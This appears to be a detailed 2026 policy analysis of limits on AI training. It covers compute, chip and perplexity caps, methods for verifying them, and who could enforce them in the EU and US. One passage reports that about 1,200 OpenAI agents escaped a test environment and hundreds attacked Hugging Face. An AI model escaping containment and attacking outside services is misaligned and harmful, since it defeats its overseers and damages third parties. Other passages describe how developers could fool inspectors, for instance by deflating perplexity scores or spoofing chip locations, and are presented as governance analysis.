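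The size of the jump after a cap ends depends mainly on how many chips a company has. A company with 100,000 H100s that has trained at 10^24 FLOP for three years could complete a run a hundred times larger, at 10^26 FLOP, within a month of the cap's end. Better training methods might not add much to this jump, because the company would already have been using them in its smaller runs. They would add to it if the rules had forbidden their use, as MIRI's rules would above 10^22 FLOP, or if they worked well only at large scale.

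Supporters of a cap can reply that the company would only return to roughly where it would have been without the cap. If so, the cap would still have delayed more capable models and given people time to prepare. The stock of chips might also grow more slowly under a cap, since companies would have less reason to build enormous training clusters. The point about chips seems only partly convincing, because companies would still buy chips for inference and could later use them for training.

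A better answer is to raise the cap in steps. Doubling the limit every six months would take more than three years to go from 10^24 to 10^26, and researchers could examine each generation of models before the next one. This works only if governments control how the limit ends. A change of government, a rival's breakthrough or the collapse of an agreement could remove it suddenly. In a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Zach Stein-Perlman raises the possibility that China steals the methods American companies have accumulated and the United States abandons its limits in response.

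The overhang argument is therefore strongest against fragile limits that let chips and research accumulate. It is weaker against limits on chip supply, because fewer chips accumulate under them.

### Capping the compute used for research

Several proposals from 2026 would limit the total compute a company uses to improve its models, however it divides that compute into runs. One design sets a hard cap on the total, taxes research compute progressively below the cap, and keeps a separate cap on single runs as a backstop.

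*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) instead proposed minimum shares of compute for other uses. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research whose code and outputs it publishes, leaving at most 5% for everything else. Auditors would not have to judge which research counts as safety work, because a company that passed off other research as safety work would have to publish any useful advance for its competitors to see.

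As an alternative, they suggest that companies wait some time, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. This would act directly on the feedback that METR studied. But an auditor would need to know what employees were asking the models to do, as well as how much compute they used.

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes some of the same people, developed the idea in November. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) want companies to disclose how they divide their compute, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move compute away from capabilities research. They define such research broadly to include experiments on algorithms and data, the training of more capable models, and internal use of AI that supports either. The definition also covers work that improves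 both safety and capabilities.

Their illustration of a company before and after the change looks like this:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, including customer data used for training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid series of advances in which AI systems improve their successors. The estimate depends on the start date, on companies complying, and on a forecast that an intelligence explosion would otherwise happen.

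A simple calculation gives a delay of the same order. Reducing the share of a company's compute spent on capabilities from 66% to 15% cuts that compute by a factor of 4.4. If it had been growing four- to fivefold a year, as training compute for leading models did from 2018 to 2024, the cut would undo about one year's growth. After that, 15% of a growing stock of chips would support more research every year, so the cap would have to keep falling to hold research at the same level. The calculation leaves out what AI assistance might add to each researcher's work. ChinaTalk gives another reason to expect a modest effect: each further step in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than one might expect.

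Larsen and Dean call the delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan (the former Biden official who criticised the 2026 draft export rule) and their colleagues are more hesitant. They would have governments encourage companies to shift resources away from the riskiest research only once automated research passes a danger threshold, and they are unsure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

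A cap on research compute covers the thousands of small experiments, the reinforcement learning and the internal use of AI that a cap on single runs leaves out. But it is difficult to enforce because it depends on the purpose of the work. Even if an inspector adds up the chip-hours, the same experiment might make a model safer, more capable or both. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's own website, concedes that its basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. Dean and Larsen are most worried that a company might use outside compute that its records don't show, or classify capabilities research as something else.

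They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If this means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% on capabilities could be using 21%, which is 40% more than allowed. The reallocation would also leave companies with chips they could switch back to research very quickly, so it reduces the overhang in methods but not in hardware.

### Limits based on perplexity

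Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a limit on a result of training instead of its inputs. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the best guide to progress is how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. The usual measure is perplexity, or its logarithm, which researchers also call the cross-entropy loss:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

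Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. Lower values are better. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a log-perplexity of about 0.70.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures this on a fixed sample of company code that it keeps out of training. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

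OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He named no first limit or starting date (do Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

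Such a limit would still bind as pretraining improves. If a new method lets a developer reach a loss of 0.70 with a tenth of the compute, the developer still has to stop at 0.70. Pachocki considers this urgent because he thinks AI could produce a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. A developer can also measure the loss during a run and stop before crossing the limit, without finishing the model and testing its abilities.

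The proposal's main weakness is that models can keep improving after pretraining. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that a limit set in 2023 slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted most of the company's progress until late 2025. Stein-Perlman makes the same objection and adds that companies would keep accumulating better methods while at the limit. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could include limits on later training, but he has not said what those limits would be.

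Models from different companies are also hard to compare, because developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other's splits it into 1,250, the figure is 0.56, and that model appears much closer to a limit. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's and would therefore appear closer to a limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead corrects this, and several OpenAI employees replied that such an adjustment would be easy. Differences in training data are harder to correct. A model trained on a lot of code would do better on OpenAI's sample than an equally capable model trained on more books.

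A limit on test performance would also give developers a reason to make an equally useful model score worse, which Stein-Perlman expects to be easy. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, its loss on that token is 0.11. Software that flattens the probability to 70% raises the loss to 0.36, although the model still ranks the same token first. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that perplexity can be unsuitable for choosing between models. An inspector could undo simple flattening by rescaling the probabilities, but would need access to the pretrained model and a secret sample of text. The inspector would find it harder to detect that a developer had deliberately left text resembling the sample out of its training data.

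## How could an inspector tell that a limit had been broken?

An inspector would check a limit on perplexity by testing the pretrained model, but limits on chips, training compute and batch size call for other evidence. To check a chip limit, the inspector needs to know where the chips are and who holds them. Checking a compute cap requires that information and the number of chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) that went into one run. For a limit on batch size, the inspector needs to know how often the chips exchange updates and how much data each update covers.

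A limit on batch size is the hardest of the three to check, because batch size is only a software setting. Chips combine their gradients over an internal network, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that this traffic is not visible from outside.

### Methods for declared sites

Most checks work only at sites that their owners have declared. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) rates such methods on a four-point scale. A "currently deployable" method has working systems or prototypes. A "near-term" method needs engineering but no basic research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept.

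| Method | What it can establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | How many chips a site has | Currently deployable |
| Cloud providers' records | Chip-hours per customer | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip over time | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Classifying work from power use and similar signals | Whether chips are training a model | Currently deployable if the operator cooperates, otherwise near-term |
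| Proof of training, including re-runs | Whether a run took place as declared | Requires R&D |
| On-chip metering | FLOP performed by each chip | Requires R&D |
| Interconnect limits outside the chip | That groups of chips cannot easily train together | Near-term |
| Interconnect limits built into the chip | The same | Speculative |

The inspection methods that are ready to use mostly count equipment and time. Methods for checking what the equipment computed are less mature, so a chip limit is much closer to being enforceable than a compute cap.

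### Counting and locating chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a two-stage process. Inspectors first establish where all the chips are at one point in time, then keep them under observation. Owners declare what they have, and inspectors visit, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any leave. A registry would give each new chip a unique identifier at the factory and record every transfer until the chip is destroyed. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories made chips at the relevant level of technology, so new chips would enter the registry from only a few places.

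Inspection needs no new technology, but it takes a lot of labour, and a visit shows only what is there that day. Software could check chips' locations between visits. A trusted server would send a chip a cryptographic challenge and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Brass and Aarne, whose work the feasibility study summarises, estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check relies on a secret key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

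They recommend relying more on tracking chips than on searching for data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and hidden buildings may be hard to find. Improvements in distributed training also let several small sites do the work of a large one.

For a limit on holdings, a reliable count of chips is nearly enough, because the inspector can multiply it by their rated performance. But the count doesn't show who is renting the chips, and the US rule on overseas data centres depends on that. Cloud providers already record each customer's chip-hours, hardware and network use for billing. Each provider knows only its own customers, though, so someone who rents from several may seem like a small customer to each. To detect this, providers would have to verify customers' identities and share what they find. Cloud billing records also don't cover companies that run their own chips.

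### Accounting for chip-hours

An inspector checking a compute cap can use a registry of chips to work out the total chip-hours available. The data centre keeps a log of what its chips did. If the inspector can confirm enough of the log, the unconfirmed chip-hours will be too few for an illegal run. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The share of a site's chip time that an inspector must account for depends on the cap. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, takes roughly 700,000 chip-hours. A site with 16,384 H100s has about 26 million chip-hours in 67 days. An illegal run would need only 2.6% of them, so the inspector would have to account for more than 97%. Over a year, the same run would take only 0.5% of the total. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the site could not break the rule in 67 days even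 if it used every chip, so the inspector would not need to know what it ran. High caps are therefore far easier to verify than low ones, at least at large sites.

A post on the Alignment Forum, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, sets a similar standard for confirming that chips are only running models for customers. Its author would be confident that checks substantially slowed training if inspectors could do at least one of three things: account for more than 95% of the computation, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or recompute outputs so thoroughly that almost no hidden information could leave with them. Nobody had demonstrated any of these at the required level when the post appeared, although according to a later edit, developing them on short notice is feasible. Accounting for 95% of the computation would still not be strict enough for MIRI's cap, because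 the other 5% of the chip-hours in the example would allow 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Re-running a sample of the work

An operator could write a false log, so the inspector has to test it. During training, the developer saves snapshots of the model at regular intervals and records which data it used between them. The inspector picks an interval at random, loads the snapshot from its start, repeats the training on the recorded data and compares the result with the snapshot from its end. If they don't match, the log is wrong. Inference is simpler to repeat, since the inspector only has to feed in the recorded requests and compare the answers.

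A sample can be small if the inspector chooses it unpredictably. If a fraction f of the logged work is false and a re-run always exposes a false entry, n re-runs have this chance of finding at least one:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 2.6% of the work is false, an inspector has a 93% chance of catching at least some of it with 100 re-runs and a 99% chance with 175. If each re-run covers an hour's work by 128 chips, 175 re-runs take 22,400 chip-hours, less than 0.1% of the site's total. If only 0.5% of the work is false, the inspector needs about 920 re-runs for a 99% chance.

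A re-run doesn't always give a clear answer. Chips that repeat the same calculation can produce slightly different results, for instance because they add numbers in a different order, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference is suspicious. The re-run also needs the developer's model and data, and a place to run them that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call such a data centre "a tall order". A cryptographic proof could in principle confirm the run without revealing the model, but the feasibility study reports that such proofs are too inefficient at this scale.

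### Recognising training by its electric current

An inspector may learn something from signals that the operator's software does not control. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detector was trained only on permitted work, in this case an idle chip or one running inference, and flagged anything that looked different.

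The detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five different ways. During a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. It does not rely on examples of training, unlike the classifiers in two earlier studies from 2026. Kimpson reports that those classifiers were 97% and 98% accurate overall, but that detection fell to as little as 43% for some disguises that were not among their examples.

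The detector depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out a permitted task, the detector raises constant alarms and the inspector notices the fault. If the operator tampers with the recording, the detector can miss training without any sign of trouble. Inspectors can run some training themselves to see whether the alarm sounds, but Kimpson found that this test exposes only some kinds of tampering. Inspectors would do better to control the chips while making the recording.

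The experiment also used only one chip, a small model of 168 million parameters, and disguises that did not adapt to the detector. If its rate of one false alarm every 8.8 hours held for every chip, a site with 16,384 chips would produce about 1,900 false alarms an hour. An inspector could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, which a large training run should produce, but nobody seems to have tested this on a real cluster.

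### Limiting the links between chips

Interconnect limits would let inspectors rely less on interpreting signals. An operator divides the chips into groups, often called pods, each large enough to run a finished model. Chips within a pod communicate at full speed, but a device at its edge restricts traffic to the outside. Requests and answers are small enough to pass, but gradients are too large. The inspector then has to check the device and make sure no other connection leads out of the pod.

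In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026), Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea under the supervision of MIRI's Aaron Scher. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by a 100-gigabit-per-second link. They trained two language models across both servers, then used other models to generate text, images and video.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
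| Ordinary training | 2–3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Training with DiLoCo | Bursts of 150–200 megabytes per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Generating text | About 10 kilobytes per second |

One proposal would limit traffic to 1 megabyte per second. DiLoCo, which synchronises copies of a model only occasionally, cut total traffic about a hundredfold but still far exceeded the limit. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, even for permitted inference. One remedy is to load models only from a server the inspector trusts, after checking that the rules allow them.

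A limit this low would make ordinary training of a large model impractically slow. If each pod held a copy of Llama 3 405B, exchanging one full set of gradients at four bytes per parameter would take nearly 19 days, compared with about six seconds for a whole training step on Meta's network.

However, the limit may be too low for commercial use. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a pod of 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for inference, compared with some 260 gigabytes per second for training. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a similar system design by the company Lucid Computing, suggests 125 megabytes per second for a pod of 72 newer chips, to leave room for images and busy periods. At that speed, the exchange for Llama 3 405B would take 3.6 hours, which leaves much more scope for training methods that synchronise rarely.

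Lucid Computing adds a router that sends each request to a random pod, so pods can't easily pass work to one another. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then need at least 350 times as many chips or as much time. This estimate deserves little weight yet, because an AI model generated the analysis behind it, and the company had not built the system or had anyone try to defeat it.

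A pod can also train a model by itself. Lucid Computing's figures imply that one rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips performs nearly 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s in training, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 40 days. An interconnect limit therefore couldn't enforce MIRI's cap without other checks. It suits a much higher cap, which a developer would need many pods to reach in a reasonable time.

Reinforcement learning is another gap, because it consists largely of inference and may need far less traffic than pretraining. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test it or methods that train only a small part of a model. Much recent progress has come after pretraining, so this seems the most important next experiment.

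The prototype also ran its monitor on the operator's own machines, and its developers call it "trivially spoofable". A serious version would need cameras, devices that the inspector controls, and searches for hidden or wireless connections. The feasibility study describes external limits as near-term and limits built into chips as speculative, because no such chip exists. It also warns that progress in distributed training makes both kinds of limit less useful in the long run.

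### Metering on the chip

A meter inside each chip could count FLOP directly, so inspectors would not have to infer the total from time and power. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. Engineers built these to find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. The counters might be useful to a regulator if companies cooperate, but they offer little protection against a government that wants to cheat.

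More secure designs would either place a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that detects tampering, or spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip itself. One proposal has 10,000 circuits of 40,000 transistors each, which together would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to the feasibility study, however, such small circuits probably don't leave enough room for protection against physical attack.

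The study cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the meters, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began in early 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and 2035. Most chips sold before then would lack the meters. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design with a separate processor, which they think engineers could develop in less than two years and add to existing chips.

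The feasibility study argues that the meters can be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find later. A state with a specialised laboratory could probably alter individual chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive. A weakness that someone introduced at the factory would be more serious, because it could affect every chip at once.

### Checking a batch size

None of these methods was designed to check batch size, but two could provide evidence about it. To re-run part of a declared training run, an inspector needs a log that specifies which tokens went into each update. If the log gave a false batch size, the re-run would normally produce a different model from the one in the next snapshot, and the inspector would see the mismatch.

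Counting updates could give a rougher check. Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the average batch size:

B = C / (6 × N × S)

The inspector would have to work out the training compute from the chip-hours, get the number of parameters from the developer, and count the training steps. Counting the steps may be possible, since Kimpson describes an earlier test that detects individual updates from the current a chip draws. Network traffic could also reveal the steps, because each one ends with an exchange of gradients. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it would have missed most of Meta's six-second steps.

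Both approaches need access to a declared site. They also work only if the law specifies which updates count when copies of a model synchronise occasionally.

### Finding undeclared sites

If a site is undeclared, the inspector must first find it. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, examined how well different detection methods work as sites get smaller. Satellite images can reveal large data centres mainly through their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual for that size. The kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels can cool a thousand H100s.

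The table combines their descriptions with the running times for H100s at 40% utilization.

| H100s | Power | Visible signs | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stand out; fits in a 12-metre container | 289 days | 79 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Ordinary commercial chillers | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 3 days | 289 days |
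| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling and power equipment | 7 hours | 29 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre that can be reliably detected has about 10,000 H100s, or 10 megawatts, if nobody tries to hide it. The number comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer, whose image classifier detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the owner conceals the site, Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody can rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

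Satellite images are much more useful for enforcing a high cap on training compute than a low one. A site with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break a cap of 10^24 FLOP within a month but would need eight years to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Satellite images become less useful as training methods improve, because the same work needs fewer chips. If efficiency triples each year, work that now takes 10,000 chips would take about 1,100 two years later.

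Electricity records can help inspectors find large data centres, which draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. However, cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw steady power, and a data centre drawing only 100 kilowatts looks like any of millions of ordinary customers. Owners can keep some of their use out of the records by generating power on site, and inspectors need the utility's cooperation to see the records. Sensors that detect vibration or noise can help confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but they have to be close by.

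Inspectors could also use supply records to trace where the chips went. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, according to which outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million. That is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is still sixty times the number of chips Meta used for Llama 3 405B. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had identified the sites of only 15% of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

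Whistleblowers can report violations that monitoring equipment misses. People have to buy, install and maintain the chips, and some of them know what the site is for. A government can offer them protection and money. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalties. However, small sites employ fewer people who could inform, and an informant takes a much greater risk in a country that runs a secret programme itself.

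Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the necessary compute shrinks, finding hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail first. Tracking new chips from a few factories should remain feasible for longer. Starting a registry early therefore leaves inspectors with fewer chips to search for later.

### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also train one model across many sites that are each too small to attract attention. MIRI's draft agreement would partly address this by requiring owners to register any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (15,840 trillion FLOP/s). The rule covers chips in one place, chips joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, and any others that work together over a network.

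Rahman (2026), one of MIRI's own researchers, tested whether the rule would be enough. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* simulates training on unregistered groups of chips connected by ordinary internet links, with up to about two years to finish. In the simulation, the hardware cost $1.6 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, $31 million for 10^25 and $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25 FLOP, that is about three times the cost of doing the same training in one place.

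The resulting models would be worse than these totals suggest. Rahman estimates that the 10^26 run would produce a model about as good as an efficient conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The simulation also goes far beyond published experiments, since the largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of 10^26. The two lower cost estimates are therefore more credible than the highest. They are also more worrying for a strict cap, because many companies could afford $1.6 million.

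MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit to the registration rule. Owners would also have to register any group of AI chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of attached fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a group of them could hold a large model and still stay below a limit on computing capacity alone. Research workstations and standard eight-chip servers would remain exempt.

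Rahman estimates that the memory limit raises the cost of an illegal 10^25 run by about 50% and requires around five times as many sites. In its announcement a month earlier, MIRI had estimated that the cost would nearly double. Either way, a large company or a state could still afford the run, so MIRI's claim that the change closes the loophole seems too strong. The larger number of sites is the more useful effect, because each one needs equipment, space and people who might talk.

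Rahman rates the other countermeasures as follows:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
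| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The last two are not recommended, because limiting everyone's internet speed would be politically impossible and a small site's traffic would not stand out. The chip registry looks the most promising, because training across many sites wastes computation and so needs more chips in total. Its weakness is the chips sold before anyone kept track. Inspecting one site may expose others, but Rahman advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, since some training methods can continue after losing a few sites.

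### What the checks reveal

The more thoroughly inspectors check a data centre, the more they can learn about the company or country that owns it. Re-running training exposes the model's parameters, training data and training methods, the things competitors would most like to steal. Re-running inference can expose users' private conversations. Even a chip registry shows its keeper how much computing power every company and army has. The feasibility study notes that an oppressive government could misuse such a registry, and that European privacy law may restrict what cloud providers can pass on.

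Interconnect limits reveal much less. The device at the edge of a pod needs to measure only the amount of traffic, so the operator can encrypt the contents, but the inspector then cannot tell which model is running or whether a small amount of training is happening inside. In Lucid Computing's version, each pod could only answer requests, so researchers who want to fine-tune models or debug software on the chips would have to work elsewhere.

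Technology could ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. Secure areas built into some chips can already prove certain facts about a program without revealing the program. According to the feasibility study, however, they did not yet work across the many chips of a large training run. Scher and Thiergart point out that more physical access for inspectors can often make up for immature technology. A government that wants verification soon would therefore have to let foreign inspectors further into its data centres than one that can wait for better chips.

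A system that checks a chip's location could also disable the chip if it moves, and the countries that design the chips would probably control that system. Importing countries may therefore fear that location checks, though meant as a safety measure, would give the US government power over their computing. Some proposals would spread that power by requiring the consent of several governments, but nobody has worked one out in detail.

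If the two sides can't agree on a check, Koopmanschap and Barten propose switching the chips off and continuing to verify that they stay off. An inspector can confirm this without learning anything about a model, but the owner loses the use of those chips for inference and research as well as training.

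## Who could enforce a limit inside one country?

When an inspector finds a breach, someone with legal authority or physical control of the chips has to act on it. As of early December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had enacted a general cap on training, so nobody in either could enforce one. Several public and private bodies already have some of the powers needed to enforce such a cap.

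| Enforcer | Power today | Power it would need | Limits it could police |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Demand information, test models, restrict sales, impose fines | A law that sets a cap and lets the Office stop a run | Compute cap, and batch size if it could read training records |
| US federal agencies | License chip exports, restrict foreign access to models, test models that companies volunteer | An act of Congress that covers training at home | Chips, and a compute cap if they had inspectors |
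| US states | Require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, audits | A state law that sets a limit, which Congress could override | Chips, by refusing sites, and a compute cap within the state |
| Cloud providers and data-centre operators | Refuse or cut off customers | A duty to identify large customers and report them | Chips, and roughly a compute cap |
| Outside auditors | Examine what the developer agrees to show | Guaranteed access, and a regulator that acts on their findings | All three |
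| Developers | Limit their own training | Permission to agree limits with competitors, and a way to prove compliance | All three |

Auditors and developers can check compliance with all three limits because they can read the training records, which include the batch size, but they have little power to punish anyone.

### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers and evaluate models itself. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk, or restrict the model's sale in Europe. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

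These rules do not cap training compute. A developer that passes 10^25 FLOP takes on duties, and if it fulfils them it may train with a hundred times as much. The Office's strongest measure is to keep a model off the European market, so a company that trains in the United States can continue if it is willing to give up sales in Europe.

Stijn Huijts, a competition lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before release are generally outside the Act's scope. This gap matters because in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of those agents ran on an internal research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. If Huijts is right, a developer could train a very large model, use it only to speed up its own research, and never come under the rules for general-purpose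 models.

To enforce a compute cap, the EU would have to forbid training runs above a stated amount of compute, apply the ban to internal models and let the AI Office halt a run in progress. Unlike the United States, the EU already has detailed rules for counting training compute.

### What the US government can do under existing law

The federal government has already used export controls to halt access to AI models. Anthropic said the controls forced it to suspend access to two models on 12 June 2026, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day. However, those restrictions applied to models that had already been trained. A company that trains a model in Texas for its own use exports nothing, so export law gives the government little power over the training.

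The Defense Production Act of 1950 might give broader authority. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make developers report large training runs. The act also lets a president allocate scarce materials for national defence, which could conceivably include AI chips. Using it to limit training would be new, and companies would almost certainly challenge it in court.

Federal testing of models has a weaker legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* points out that Congress has not formally authorised the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre. An executive order of June 2026 created a process for developers to share models with the government before release, which ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes as voluntary.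 The government may have more influence in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach.

Lifland and colleagues claim that the government could already require companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. Their simplest order would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, which would pause training while the order lasted. This may be practical for a short emergency, but it is much less clear which existing statute would authorise it.

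### What Congress would have to add

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The new Congress meets in January, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. President Trump has resisted binding rules, and to override a veto with every member voting, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

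| Proposal | Who would act | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Allow bounds on the growth of capabilities or on development inputs; block unsafe models | Bipartisan discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Require approval before release | Democratic bill in the Senate |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | A new regulator in the Commerce Department and private verifiers | Require audits and disclosure, including when AI helps build new models | Democratic revision of a bipartisan bill |
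| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Pause advanced development until rules exist; ban superintelligence permanently | Introduced in September, in committee |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department, through a federal judge | Suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Private draft |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving an agency general power over these quantities. According to the draft quoted by Hashim and colleagues, CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Chips and training compute are plainly inputs, but a court might not count batch size, because it is a setting. Companies would apparently specify the bounds themselves, so the rule's effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject bounds that were too loose.

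Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If training compute kept growing four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs would have grown eight- to elevenfold by the time CAISI could set its first bound.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would stop training sooner. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that development of the most advanced systems would pause until a new federal department had safety rules. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold at 10^25 operations, which would make the pause a temporary compute cap. Individuals who broke the law could face 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty",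 in the words of the sponsors' press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The bill faced long odds under the Republican majority, and a veto would be likely even under a Democratic one.

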